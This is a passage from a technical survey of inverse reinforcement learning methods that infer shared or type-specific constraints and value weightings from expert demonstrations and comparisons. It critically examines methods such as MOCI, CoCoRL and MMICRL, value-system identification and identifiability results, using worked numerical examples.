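MOCI's error is about a ninth of the next best method's, but the older methods did so badly that beating them is only weak evidence that MOCI is good. A method that gave every cell a 50% chance of being forbidden would also score 0.25.

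The likely reason is that both older methods require the experts' reward as an input, and no single reward describes both the experts who prefer grass and those who prefer rock. Whatever reward they are given, they will misclassify some of the experts' preferences as prohibitions. Much of the field also assumes that the reward is known. For example, *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) takes the reward as given and infers only the constraints.

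MOCI differs from the older methods in that it learns the reward and allows for several types of expert. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shah and colleagues used an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. They ran MOCI with one expert type and with two on the same mixed demonstrations, in 50 runs with a threshold of 0.05.

| | One type | Two types |
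|---|---|---|
| Constraint error | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Share of inferred prohibitions that were real | 0.857 | 0.869 |
| Share of real prohibitions found | 0.935 | 0.955 |
| Log-likelihood per trajectory | −203.732 | −203.699 |

Adding a second type makes little difference to the prohibitions. These rates fit a grid of 36 cells, four of them forbidden. On such a grid, the version with one type would have wrongly banned 35 open cells and missed 13 forbidden ones over the 50 runs, a total of 48 mistakes in 1,800 cells. The version with two types would have wrongly banned 33 and missed 9, a total of 42. The constraint error also varied between runs by about ten times the difference between the two versions' averages.

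A single type with learned weights achieves nearly all of MOCI's lead over the older methods, though the comparison is rough because the grids seem to differ. Little of the lead comes from the mixture, and most probably comes from learning the reward instead of assuming it.

Shah and colleagues say only that the effect on the constraints is in the favourable direction. They report a statistically significant gain in likelihood, but it is tiny. A gain of 0.033 makes each trajectory about 3% more probable, and over 20 trajectories it would total about 0.7. Akaike's information criterion, a common rule for comparing models, requires a gain of 1 for each extra parameter, and a second type adds several parameters.

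The mixture could still be useful for learning preferences. An agent that serves a grass-lover needs that person's weights, but the ablation doesn't measure how well MOCI recovers them. A more direct test would measure how well each type's weights predict that type's behaviour on a new grid.

### Finding shared constraints without types

If the types matter so little for the prohibitions, a method for learning only the prohibitions may not need the types. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already presented such a method, CoCoRL, for experts who obey the same constraints but have different, unknown rewards. Shah and colleagues do not compare MOCI with CoCoRL.

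CoCoRL makes no attempt to learn what the experts want. It computes each expert's feature expectations $\mu_k$ and treats every weighted average of them as safe. If the true constraint is a limit on a weighted sum of features, $c\cdot\mu \le \epsilon$, and every expert respects it, then for non-negative $\lambda_k$ that add up to 1,

$$c\cdot\sum_k\lambda_k\mu_k = \sum_k\lambda_k\,(c\cdot\mu_k) \le \epsilon.$$

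Every such average therefore also satisfies the constraint, even if the experts are bad at their tasks. Lindner and colleagues also prove that the safe set converges to the true one when the experts are nearly optimal. In their driving simulation, the constraints led to safe behaviour, whereas alternatives based on IRL often performed poorly and learned unsafe policies.

CoCoRL has to be conservative to provide this guarantee. It rules out everything outside the range of its demonstrations, whereas MOCI permits an unvisited state unless the experts had a reason to go there. Liu and colleagues object in their survey that a learner like CoCoRL can do little more than replicate the demonstrated behaviour, and may perform very poorly on a new task.

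*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* falls between the two. It uses a learned model of the environment to generate alternatives that are close to the demonstrations but would have earned more reward, and treats these as evidence of a prohibition. But identifying them requires a known reward, at least in the paper's main setting.

### How many types, and how strict a rule?

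Shah and colleagues note that MOCI's users have to choose the number of types in advance, although real recordings rarely reveal it. They add that with too few types, MOCI combines different behaviours into one distorted reward, and with too many, it splits one behaviour into redundant groups.

The second error may be fairly harmless. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues allowed for five groups in their puddle grid, and the algorithm found the two real policies plus three copies. Shah and colleagues suggest inferring the number of types from the data with a Dirichlet process mixture, which can add new groups as needed. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, built such a method for rewards but not prohibitions.

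MOCI is also limited to inferring hard constraints, so a single violation in the demonstrations is enough to prevent it from inferring a rule, as with Scobee and Sastry's method.

This problem is more serious for MOCI than for methods that learn from one careful expert, because a crowd is more likely to include somebody who breaks the rule. If drivers break a limit on 1% of trips, the chance of at least one violation is 18% in 20 trips, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. MOCI needs many trips to avoid inferring false prohibitions, but each additional trip makes it more likely to miss a real one. For most social and legal norms, it would need to tolerate some violations before large recordings became useful.

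### When each type has its own rules

Some rules don't apply to everyone. A loaded truck must keep a longer distance from the vehicle ahead than a car does, and an agent that applied the car's rule to a truck could cause an accident. *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this case, called MMICRL. It reverses MOCI's assumption, so every type of agent pursues the same known reward but has its own constraints.

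MMICRL identifies types by how often they take each action in each state. Only one policy can produce a given pattern of frequencies, so two types with different policies must differ somewhere. For each type $z$, a neural network estimates a density $p(s,a\mid z)$ over states and actions. If all types are equally common, the probability that type $z$ produced a trajectory is

$$P(z\mid\tau) = \frac{\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau}p(s,a\mid z)}{\sum_{z'}\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau}p(s,a\mid z')}.$$

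Qiao and colleagues classify whole trajectories because different types often behave alike at any given moment. Suppose a truck and a car behave identically at 48 of 50 steps, and the action observed at each of the other two is three times as probable for a truck. A classifier that uses only single steps can't distinguish them at 48 of the 50. Starting from even odds, the whole trajectory gives odds of 9 to 1 that the vehicle is a truck.

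Training then repeats a cycle:

1. Run the current policy for each type and fit the densities to the results, whose types are known.
2. Assign each demonstration to the type under which it is most probable.
3. Update each type's constraint network as in ICRL, by comparing its demonstrations with the behaviour of its policy.
4. Improve each policy within its constraints, with a bonus for acting like its own type and unlike the others.

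Qiao and colleagues tested this on two types of simulated robot, one barred from a region on one side of the starting point and the other from a region on the opposite side. The table gives the percentage of test runs in which each type broke its own constraint.

| Robot | ICRL, one constraint for both types | MMICRL |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100 and 50 | 0 and 0 |
| Ant | 0 and 67 | 0 and 0 |
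| Swimmer | 79 and 100 | 55 and 28 |
| Walker | 100 and 100 | 31 and 25 |

ICRL learns a single constraint, which can't express opposite rules, so it was bound to fail for at least one type. MMICRL is clearly better, but its swimmers and walkers still broke their rules far too often, and the results are noisy because they average only three training runs. A variant that identified types from single steps did much worse with the half-cheetah and the ant, with violation rates between 25% and 93%. This supports classifying whole trajectories.

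The method can also recover from early mistakes. When Qiao and colleagues gave 20% of the demonstrations random labels in the first round, final performance hardly suffered. The assumed number of types matters more. In grid worlds, assuming three types when there were two caused no violations, but assuming two when there were three led to violations in 33% of runs. As in the puddle grid, overestimating the number of types seems safer than underestimating it.

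Qiao and colleagues also tried recorded traffic from German motorways. One group of cars stayed at least 20 metres from other vehicles, and another stayed at least 40 metres away. The learned policies kept above 20 metres for the first group and mostly above 40 for the second. Qiao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

### Which assumption suits which setting

In the motorway example, the inferred constraints depend on which assumption is used. Because some cars drive 30 metres behind others, MOCI would treat that distance as allowed for everyone. It would treat the second group's longer distances as a preference, which an agent could give up when in a hurry. MMICRL would infer that the second group must never come closer than 40 metres. That is correct if the group consists of trucks with long braking distances, and MOCI's answer would then be dangerous. But if the group consists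 of cautious people in ordinary cars, MOCI is correct and MMICRL has treated a preference as a prohibition. The recordings could be identical in both cases, so choosing between the methods requires information from outside the data.

Assuming that constraints are shared suits rules meant for everyone, such as speed limits, one-way streets and lane boundaries. It also makes learning easier. In the simulations in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents learn norms from one another. Each agent assumes that the others already know and follow a common set of norms, so it can infer those norms without first working out what the others believe about them.

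Separate constraints for each type of agent suit rules that depend on an agent's role, licence or body, provided that the types have the same goal. They need more data than shared constraints because each type's rules have to be inferred from its own demonstrations. If 20 trajectories are split evenly between two types, and each trajectory has a 5% chance of crossing a particular permitted cell, there is about a 60% chance that none of a given type's trajectories cross it. The chance falls to 36% when the two types' trajectories are pooled.

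A designer can sometimes avoid the choice by adding the relevant difference to the state. If the state records whether the vehicle is a truck, "no truck within 40 metres" is a rule that everyone shares, and MOCI could learn it. This works only if the recordings include the vehicle type, which Qiao and colleagues say is often missing or unreliable.

Shah and colleagues propose cancer treatment as a future application. Patients share clinical guidelines and limits on toxicity, but some will accept severe side effects for a longer life and others would rather have gentler treatment. MOCI seems well suited to these differences in preference. However, Shah and colleagues also note that patients respond differently to the same therapy. A dose that is safe for one patient may be too toxic for another, so patients may differ in their constraints as well as their preferences. Neither method models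 both differences, because MOCI allows only preferences to vary and MMICRL allows only constraints to vary.

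## Learning what values mean and how each person weighs them

MOCI's grass-lovers and rock-lovers disagree about features visible on the grid. People also disagree about values such as fairness or sustainability, but no sensor measures how fair or sustainable an action is. Before a learner can infer how much a driver cares about sustainability, it needs a measure of how sustainable each route is.

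*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) splits value learning into two tasks. The first, value grounding, uses experts' comparisons to learn how far a trajectory serves each named value, and the result is meant to hold for a whole society. The second, value system identification, then uses one agent's behaviour to learn how that agent weighs the values.

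In this framework, a value starts as a label, such as "efficiency". An alignment function gives every trajectory a score for that value, and the grounding function consists of the alignment functions for all the values. An agent's value system is its overall ranking of the trajectories, with ties allowed.

### Two routes and two values

Suppose a driver can take a short, congested route through the city centre or a slightly slower highway. The efficiency score measures time taken and the sustainability score measures fuel used, both as negative numbers. The driver gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1.

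| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the highway, although it is less efficient than the city route and efficiency has more weight than sustainability. In a weighted sum, a large gain in sustainability can make up for a small loss in efficiency. Under a strict ranking, where sustainability only breaks ties on efficiency, the driver would go through the city.

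The result depends on the units, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn. Halving the unit of time doubles both efficiency scores. The same weights then give −9.2 for the city and −9.6 for the highway, which reverses the preference. To describe the same driver in the new units, the weights would have to be 1 and 1. So "efficiency matters twice as much to this driver" has no meaning without the units, much as $\lambda$ in the Pac-Man experiment had no meaning without the scale of the learned reward.

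### What the framework takes for granted

Somebody has to list the relevant values beforehand, and people have to mean roughly the same thing by each. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about meaning, since fairness may mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal workload to another. They think some fields have a consensus, and cite autonomy and beneficence in medicine. Without a consensus, the learner will treat a difference in meaning as a difference in weight. For example, if the grounding defined fairness as equal workloads, a worker who cares deeply about balanced give and take would seem not to care about fairness.

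A trajectory's score for a value must also be the sum of the scores for its steps. This works for fuel use but less well for an equal workload, which depends on how the totals compare at the end of the week. The weights can't be negative, so an agent can be indifferent to a value but not opposed to it. Because the overall score is a weighted sum, a compromise outside the convex coverage set can't score highest under any weights.

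The strictest assumption is that agents choose rationally according to their values, and that anything else, such as personal needs and goals, only breaks ties. Under this assumption, a driver who speeds home because a child is waiting would appear to value efficiency.

The model has no separate component for norms. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the transition probabilities can represent them, since an action that breaks a norm may lead to a state in which the agent gets caught and punished. This accounts for a driver who keeps to the speed limit for fear of a fine, but a driver who would do so on an empty road with no cameras fits the model only if lawfulness is one of the listed values.

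### Grounding the values

Demonstrations are a poor source for learning the grounding. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of an agent that can choose $a$, $b$ or $c$ and always chooses $a$. Any reward that ranks $a$ highest explains this, so the learner cannot tell whether $b$ serves the value better than $c$. That matters when values conflict, because the best compromise is often second-best for each value.

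Simple comparisons would reveal the order of $b$ and $c$, but not the size of the gap. Knowing only that the city route is faster doesn't settle what our driver will do. With a gap of 0.3 the driver takes the highway, and with a gap of 3 the driver would go through the city. The method therefore uses graded comparisons. For trajectories $\tau$ and $\tau'$ with alignment scores $A(\tau)$ and $A(\tau')$, the grade is

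$$y = \frac{e^{A(\tau)}}{e^{A(\tau)}+e^{A(\tau')}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, but $y$ now measures how much better one trajectory is than the other, whereas in MORAL it was the probability of a judge's choice. Comparing the city route with the highway gives a grade of 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability. Applying $\ln\frac{y}{1-y}$ to these grades recovers the original gaps between the scores, 0.3 and −0.8.

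For each value, a neural network learns a reward for single steps by repeating three operations:

1. Take a batch of graded pairs.
2. Add up the network's current rewards along each trajectory, and compute the grade $p$ that they imply.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the average of $-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$, which is smallest when $p$ equals $y$.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if training reaches the optimum and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant, which cancels in any comparison of two trajectories. They also prove that multiplying every value's scores by the same positive number preserves the order of all weighted sums. Multiplying only one value's scores can change this order, as the example with the halved time units showed.

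If the true reward is linear in $p$ features, $p+1$ well-chosen trajectories are enough to recover it exactly. But nobody knows in advance which trajectories those are, and the experiments used thousands of comparisons.

People can't be expected to produce grades like 0.57, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that they rate each trajectory on a scale, say from 1 to 5, and that the ratings replace the scores in the formula. The size of the gaps between ratings then depends on the scale. If people rated efficiency out of 10 and sustainability out of 5, the efficiency gaps would be about twice as large, and the learned weights would shift to compensate.

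### Identifying the weights

Once each value has a reward function, the second task is maximum entropy IRL with values in place of features. The agent's reward is $w\cdot R_V(s,a)$, where $R_V$ is the vector of value rewards, and only the weights $w$ are unknown. The algorithm starts with random weights and makes the usual maximum entropy updates, comparing how often the agent takes each action in each state with how often it would do so under the current weights.

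### Firefighters

One of the two test environments has 1,200 states and simulates a fire in a high-rise building. Its values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even under hard conditions. Evacuating people from an intense fire while knowing little about the building serves proximity well but may be unprofessional, because the firefighter could die.

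The value rewards are hard to ground because they follow rules that depend on the situation. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues trained networks to learn these rewards from 10,000 graded pairs. Under each of the six weightings they applied, the learned rewards agreed with the true ones on about 99% of random comparisons.

Identification then recovered all six pairs of weights to within 0.002. For example, it estimated weights of 0.201 and 0.800 for an agent whose true weights were 0.2 and 0.8. The learned policies also matched the originals on both values.

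However, the learner was tested under ideal conditions. The simulated firefighters chose their actions by the same maximum entropy rule that the learner assumes, and the learner received the exact frequencies from their policies, which is equivalent to having unlimited demonstrations. Real firefighters attend a limited number of fires and may choose their actions by a different rule.

### Drivers in Shanghai

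The other environment is a part of Shanghai's road network with 714 segments. The values are sustainability (low fuel consumption), comfort (which is lower on fast roads) and efficiency (short travel time). Grounding was easy because the model's three inputs were fuel, comfort cost and time, so it only had to match each input to its value. It ranked every test pair correctly.

Identification was harder. The table shows six of the ten simulated drivers, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. The last column shows how often the learned rewards and weights ranked two random trajectories in the same order as the driver would.

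| True weights | Learned weights | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.941, 0.004, 0.055 | 99.0% |

The driver in the first row gives sustainability no weight, but the method assigned it about 15%. Despite this error, the learned policy chose the same routes as the original in every run and for every driver, except for ties between equally good routes.

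Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that the values are correlated. Cars in this network burn less fuel on faster roads, so a route that saves time usually saves fuel too, and weight can shift between these two values without changing the best route. In their averages, the driver who ignores sustainability (first row) and the one who cares equally about all three values (fifth row) differ by at most 0.002 in fuel, comfort and time scores, on totals between about 5 and 9.

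The firefighters' weights are probably also much easier to recover because the firefighters choose at random, with probabilities that shift whenever the weights do. The simulated drivers always take the best route, so a small change in their weights has no effect until another route becomes better.

The near-perfect fifth row may therefore be partly luck. The algorithm stops adjusting the weights as soon as the routes match, so the final weights depend on the starting weights. The table averages ten runs from random starting points, which tends to pull the results towards the middle of the range of weights that fit. Equal weights are already in the middle. In the other rows, the largest weight came out too low or the zeros came out too high, as one would expect from this averaging.

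### Can we read the weights as a person's values?

The learned weights are good enough to predict what these drivers will do on this map, but they don't justify telling a driver "15% of what you care about is sustainability", because a sustainability weight of zero explains the same trips.

The difference would also matter on a new road. Suppose a steep short cut saves 1 unit of time but uses 4 extra units of fuel, with no difference in comfort. The first driver in the table gains 0.67 from the short cut and takes it. Under the learned weights, the short cut gives a loss of about 0.15, so an agent acting for this driver would avoid it to save fuel that the driver doesn't care about. The 95% agreement on random trajectories doesn't test for this, because those trajectories come from the same network, with the same link between time and fuel.

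The learned weight on comfort was within about 0.07 of the true value for all ten drivers, while the weight on efficiency was off by as much as 0.22. A careful user could report the comfort weight on its own, but only the combined weight of the other two. To separate those two, the user would have to observe or ask about cases in which saving time uses more fuel.

A single set of weights may also fail to describe how a person weighs values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a driver who generally prefers efficiency but favours sustainability in densely populated areas. They propose weights that depend on the context, and leave experiments with real data on sequential decisions to future work.

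In the follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) argue that rewards learned from behaviour may identify the best option but misjudge the others. They instead ask agents to compare pairs of trajectories, on each value and overall, and say only which is better or that the two are equal. The algorithm learns one grounding of the values for the whole society, groups agents who weigh the values similarly, and trains a policy for each group.

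Two measures help determine the number of clusters. Representativeness is the average share of an agent's comparisons that its cluster's weights reproduce, and conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar clusters disagree. Giving every driver a separate cluster would maximize representativeness, but conciseness would drop to zero if two drivers had the same tastes. MOCI has no comparable check, and its users have to guess the number of types.

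### Objectives that nobody has named

Both methods need a list of values and people to judge trajectories by each one. In *Learning from Diverse Experts*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to do without the separate judgements. Their method, MOIQ, learns a vector of rewards for each expert from demonstrations and penalises differences between the experts' vectors. The resulting agreement, which they call "reward consensus", plays the same role as a shared grounding, because the experts agree on what each objective is worth at each step and disagree only on the weights.

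A small example shows why consensus helps. Suppose one driver weighs two objectives at 0.8 and 0.2, another weighs them at 0.2 and 0.8, and their behaviour reveals that a certain road is worth 0.2 to the first driver and 0.8 to the second. Neither driver's behaviour alone determines the road's reward on each objective. If both drivers share the same rewards, the only solution is 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second. A third driver with equal weights should then value the road at 0.5, even though there are no demonstrations from that driver. In line with this, Yang and colleagues report that MOIQ transfers to preferences absent from the demonstrations.

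The example works only because the weights are known. Yang and colleagues use demonstrations annotated with the experts' preferences, and train another network to predict missing annotations. They found MOIQ competitive when annotations were few and noisy, and close to expert performance when every demonstration had one. But an annotator who labels a demonstration "0.8 and 0.2" must have some idea of what the two objectives are. The method requires people to judge how each expert weighs the values, instead of judging each trajectory by each value.

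*Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* requires only two sets of demonstrations, from experts with different preferences. It builds a series of policies with different trade-offs and combines them in one model that lets users choose the balance they prefer. The method is more useful for offering a choice of behaviours than for learning what a particular expert values.

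### Weights from noisy preferences

*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) uses only overall comparisons between trajectories, without demonstrations or questions about separate values. It assumes that a person has hidden weights $w$ and compares trajectories by their weighted returns, with noise that follows the Bradley–Terry model. The algorithm fits $w$ by logistic regression on many resampled subsets of the comparisons. The fitted vectors span a "reward cone", a range of plausible weights. The algorithm then draws weights from the cone, computes the best policy for each draw, and keeps the policies that are Pareto-optimal among those found.

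The algorithm takes the reward vector as an input and uses it to compute the differences in return, so it learns only the weights and not the rewards, despite the paper's title. In effect, it does value system identification from comparisons instead of behaviour, and it needs a grounding from another source.

Cherukuri and Lala state that estimating the weights of $d$ objectives to within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of comparisons proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes four times as many. Their proof as written supports only $d/\varepsilon^4$, under which halving the error takes sixteen times as many, because it bounds the squared error by a quantity that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons. The stated rate is usual for logistic regression and is probably right, but it needs a different proof.

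The main test is a thermostat with three temperatures, three actions and two objectives, saving energy and comfort. The simulated user's true weights were 0.3 for saving energy and 0.7 for comfort, and the method recovered 0.232 and 0.768 on average. This error of 0.068 in each weight raises the value of a unit of comfort from 2.3 units of energy saving to 3.3.

| Method | Total error in the weights | Spread of policies |
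|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.354 | 4.50 |
| Single logistic regression | 0.139 | 0 |
| Cherukuri and Lala's method | 0.136 | 0.33 |

Ordinary logistic regression recovers the weights about as well as Cherukuri and Lala's method. They say the advantage of their method is that it offers a range of policies, while regression gives only one. However, the simulated user has a single set of weights, so the width of the cone reflects the learner's uncertainty and would shrink towards zero as comparisons accumulated. The range is therefore more useful as a warning about what the learner doesn't know yet than as a guide to which trade-offs the person would accept.

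The method also handled three objectives. Its total error was 0.199 with air quality added to the thermostat task and 0.129 in a grid world. All the users in these tests were simulated.

### When a person can't choose

As Drago and colleagues observe in their work on "incomparable" verdicts, Cherukuri and Lala's user has several objectives but adds them up before answering. The same is true of every driver in the Shanghai experiment. Once the weights are fixed, such a person has a single scalar reward that ranks all trajectories, so for any two, either one is better or they are exactly equal.

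People sometimes can't decide between two options, even when they don't consider them equally good. Suppose a driver is torn between a fast route and a safe one. If the two were exactly equal to the driver, making the fast route one minute faster would settle the matter, but the driver may well remain undecided. No scalar reward can represent this indecision, because if it scores the two routes equally, any improvement to the fast route must put it ahead.

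Drago and colleagues keep the objectives separate and allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. Let $\delta$ be the vector of differences between the trajectories on $d$ objectives. Each answer receives a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | half the sum of $\delta$ |
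| Second is better | minus half the sum of $\delta$ |
| Equal | $\alpha$ |
| Incomparable | $\gamma\sqrt d\,\mathrm{std}(\delta)+\beta$ |

The standard deviation is large when the objectives favour different options. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how readily the person gives the last two answers, and $\gamma$ describes how sensitive the person is to this conflict. With $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the driver prefers the first route 88% of the time if it is 3 points better on both speed and safety. If it is 3 points better on speed but 3 points worse on safety, the driver calls the routes incomparable 70% of the time. A scalar reward with equal weights would treat the second pair as a tie.

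Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats the four answers sensibly can have a convex fitting problem, where any local optimum is also global. Such a model has to make "incomparable" a likely answer when the first route is faster but less safe, and also when it is slower but safer, but not halfway between these cases, where the routes are equal. They give a procedure for two objectives that still finds the best fit if one exists, but leave the problem open for three.

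Even a perfect fit would not reveal the individual objectives, because in this model the answers depend only on the sum of the differences and on their spread. With two objectives, a learner can't tell which is speed and which is safety. It also can't tell how large the conflict is, because a very sensitive person facing a small conflict gives the same answers as a less sensitive person facing a large one. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit equally well. Asking about one named value at a time avoids this confusion, because the learner knows which value each answer is about.

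## What demonstrations leave undetermined

A learner that can't ask people questions can learn only from their behaviour, and the methods for inferring norms from behaviour all treat avoidance as evidence. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) state this assumption in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, where a constraint forbids highly rewarding behaviour that the expert "could have taken but chose not to".

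Suppose a driver never crosses a certain bridge. The bridge may be closed to private traffic, or the driver may dislike heights, have never had an errand on the other side, or drive a truck too heavy for the bridge. These explanations imply different behaviour when circumstances change. A driver who dislikes heights will cross if the detour gets long enough, one without errands will cross when an errand comes up, and the truck driver will cross in a lighter vehicle. A driver who obeys a ban will stay off the bridge in all these cases.

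Most methods exclude the rival explanations by assumption. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, so constraint inference usually takes the reward as known. The known reward is meant to cover the driver's dislikes, and a model of the environment is meant to cover each driver's destination and each vehicle's capabilities. If the reward leaves out the fear of heights, or the model treats the truck as a car, the learner will infer a ban that doesn't exist.

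### A penalty or a ban?

Even with a correct model, it is hard to tell a ban from a large penalty. Suppose a driver has two routes home that are equally good, except that one uses a street with a penalty of 5 units. Under the maximum entropy model, a driver who is free to use the street does so on $1/(1+e^5)$, or 0.67%, of trips. The probability of avoiding it on all of 20 trips is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-5}}\right)^{20} \approx 0.87.$$

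Under a ban, the probability of 20 trips without a violation is 1, so observing them multiplies the odds in favour of a ban by only 1/0.87, or about 1.14. With a penalty of 3, the probability is about 0.38 and the factor is 2.6. The table also shows how many trips without a violation are needed to move from even odds to 20 to 1 in favour of a ban.

| Penalty | Chance of avoiding the street on all 20 trips | Trips needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
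|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 10 |
| 3 | 38% | 62 |
| 5 | 87% | about 450 |
| 10 | 99.9% | about 66,000 |

One unusual trip can provide as much evidence as hundreds of ordinary ones. Suppose roadworks make the other route 80 minutes slower, and the driver loses 0.1 units per minute. Taking the penalised street now saves 8 units and incurs a penalty of 5, so a driver with that penalty would take it 95% of the time. If the driver still goes the long way round, that single trip favours a ban over that penalty by 21 to 1. But the trip is only evidence against penalties that are small compared with 8 units. A driver with a penalty of 20 would almost certainly have gone the long way round too, and for any finite set of trips, some large enough penalty fits almost as well as a ban.

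### What unlimited data can recover

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse of constraint inference, where the learner knows the constraints and must infer the reward. They ask whether the true reward is identifiable, meaning whether any amount of data could single it out.

Earlier work showed that maximum causal entropy IRL without constraints can recover the reward up to potential shaping, a change to the reward that cancels along a trajectory. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this generally fails when a constraint is active, meaning that the demonstrator reaches the constraint's limit.

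Their smallest example has one state and two actions. It could describe a delivery driver who values a toll road 2 units more than the free road, but whose employer pays the toll on at most three quarters of trips. Without the cap, the driver would take the toll road on $e^2/(1+e^2)$, or 88%, of trips; with it, the driver takes the toll road on exactly 75%. An observer who doesn't know about the cap will conclude that the driver values the toll road $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, units more than the free road, and will wrongly expect the driver to keep taking it on 75% of trips if the employer removes the cap. An observer who knows about the cap can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1 units, since a driver for whom it was 2, 10 or 100 would behave identically.

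In general, the rewards that fit an entropy-seeking demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ are those of the form

$$r(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a\mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s) + \sum_i \xi_i\,c_i(s,a),$$

where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, the sum covers the active constraints, $c_i$ is the cost that constraint $i$ limits, and each $\xi_i$ can be any number from zero upwards. For the delivery driver, $\xi$ is 0.9 under the true reward, the gap between 2 and 1.1.

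Each $\xi_i$ sets the penalty for violating a constraint. For suitable values of $\xi_i$, the constrained demonstrator behaves exactly like an unconstrained one whose reward is $r-\sum_i\xi_i c_i$. If both the reward and the constraint are unknown, behaviour in a single setting can therefore reveal this difference but not how to divide it between the two. MOCI infers both, so it needs further assumptions, such as that prohibitions are hard constraints shared by everyone.

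### What transfer requires

Ambiguity about the reward is harmless as long as all the rewards that fit the demonstrations lead to the same behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, under certain technical conditions, this remains true for every small change to the transition probabilities and every choice of cost limits only if each of these rewards equals the true reward plus a constant. They prove this by finding two slightly altered environments in which any other difference between rewards would lead to different behaviour.

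If the learner considers every possible reward, this requirement fails in any environment with more than one state, because shaping alone leaves too much freedom. A designer can meet it by restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features, provided no such sum looks like shaping, a constraint's cost or a mixture of the two. The delivery driver's reward would fail if one of its features was "uses the toll road", because that is what the cap limits. Checking this condition takes a simple calculation of matrix ranks, but it requires the transition probabilities and the constraints, so a learner that still has to discover the norm can't do it.

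Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested these results on a grid of 36 cells, in which the expert could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two restricted areas. One set of features covered only the 20 cells on the edge and passed the rank check, while the other covered all 36 and failed it. The learners received the expert's exact long-run behaviour, so limited data did not affect the results. The table shows how much value each learned policy lost, measured by the expert's true reward.

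| Learner | Same limits as the expert | Limits lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the constraints, 20 features | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Knows the constraints, 36 features | almost 0 | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the constraints, 20 features | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the constraints, 36 features | 0.010 | 0.59 |

Failing the rank check did little harm here, but ignoring the constraints did a lot. With 36 features, the learner that ignored the constraints could imitate the expert quite well by giving the restricted areas a low reward. It then did worst of all when the constraints no longer applied, because its learned reward still penalised those areas.

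### When a violation can no longer be avoided

Constraint inference is ambiguous in a further way, even if the reward is known and everybody obeys the norm. Suppose a tree has fallen across a narrow road. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If it is still travelling at that speed 20 metres from the tree, it hasn't hit anything yet, but it is certain to. Careful drivers are never in that state, so a learner that sees only careful drivers may mark it as forbidden, even if the norm forbids only the collision.

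If a driver must avoid a tree, control theorists call the states in which the car hits the tree the failure set. The backward reachable tube is the larger set of states from which a collision is inevitable under the worst possible disturbances, such as wind, whatever the controller does. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that safe demonstrations can't distinguish a ban on the failure set from a ban on the tube. The two bans permit the same policies, because the tube includes the failure set and entering the tube leads to a collision under those disturbances.

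They also prove that an idealised learner identifies exactly the tube if the expert visits every safe state at least occasionally. This learner forbids the states that an unconstrained policy visits but the expert does not. Real experts leave many safe states unvisited, so the learner can wrongly forbid them, as MOCI did on its grid.

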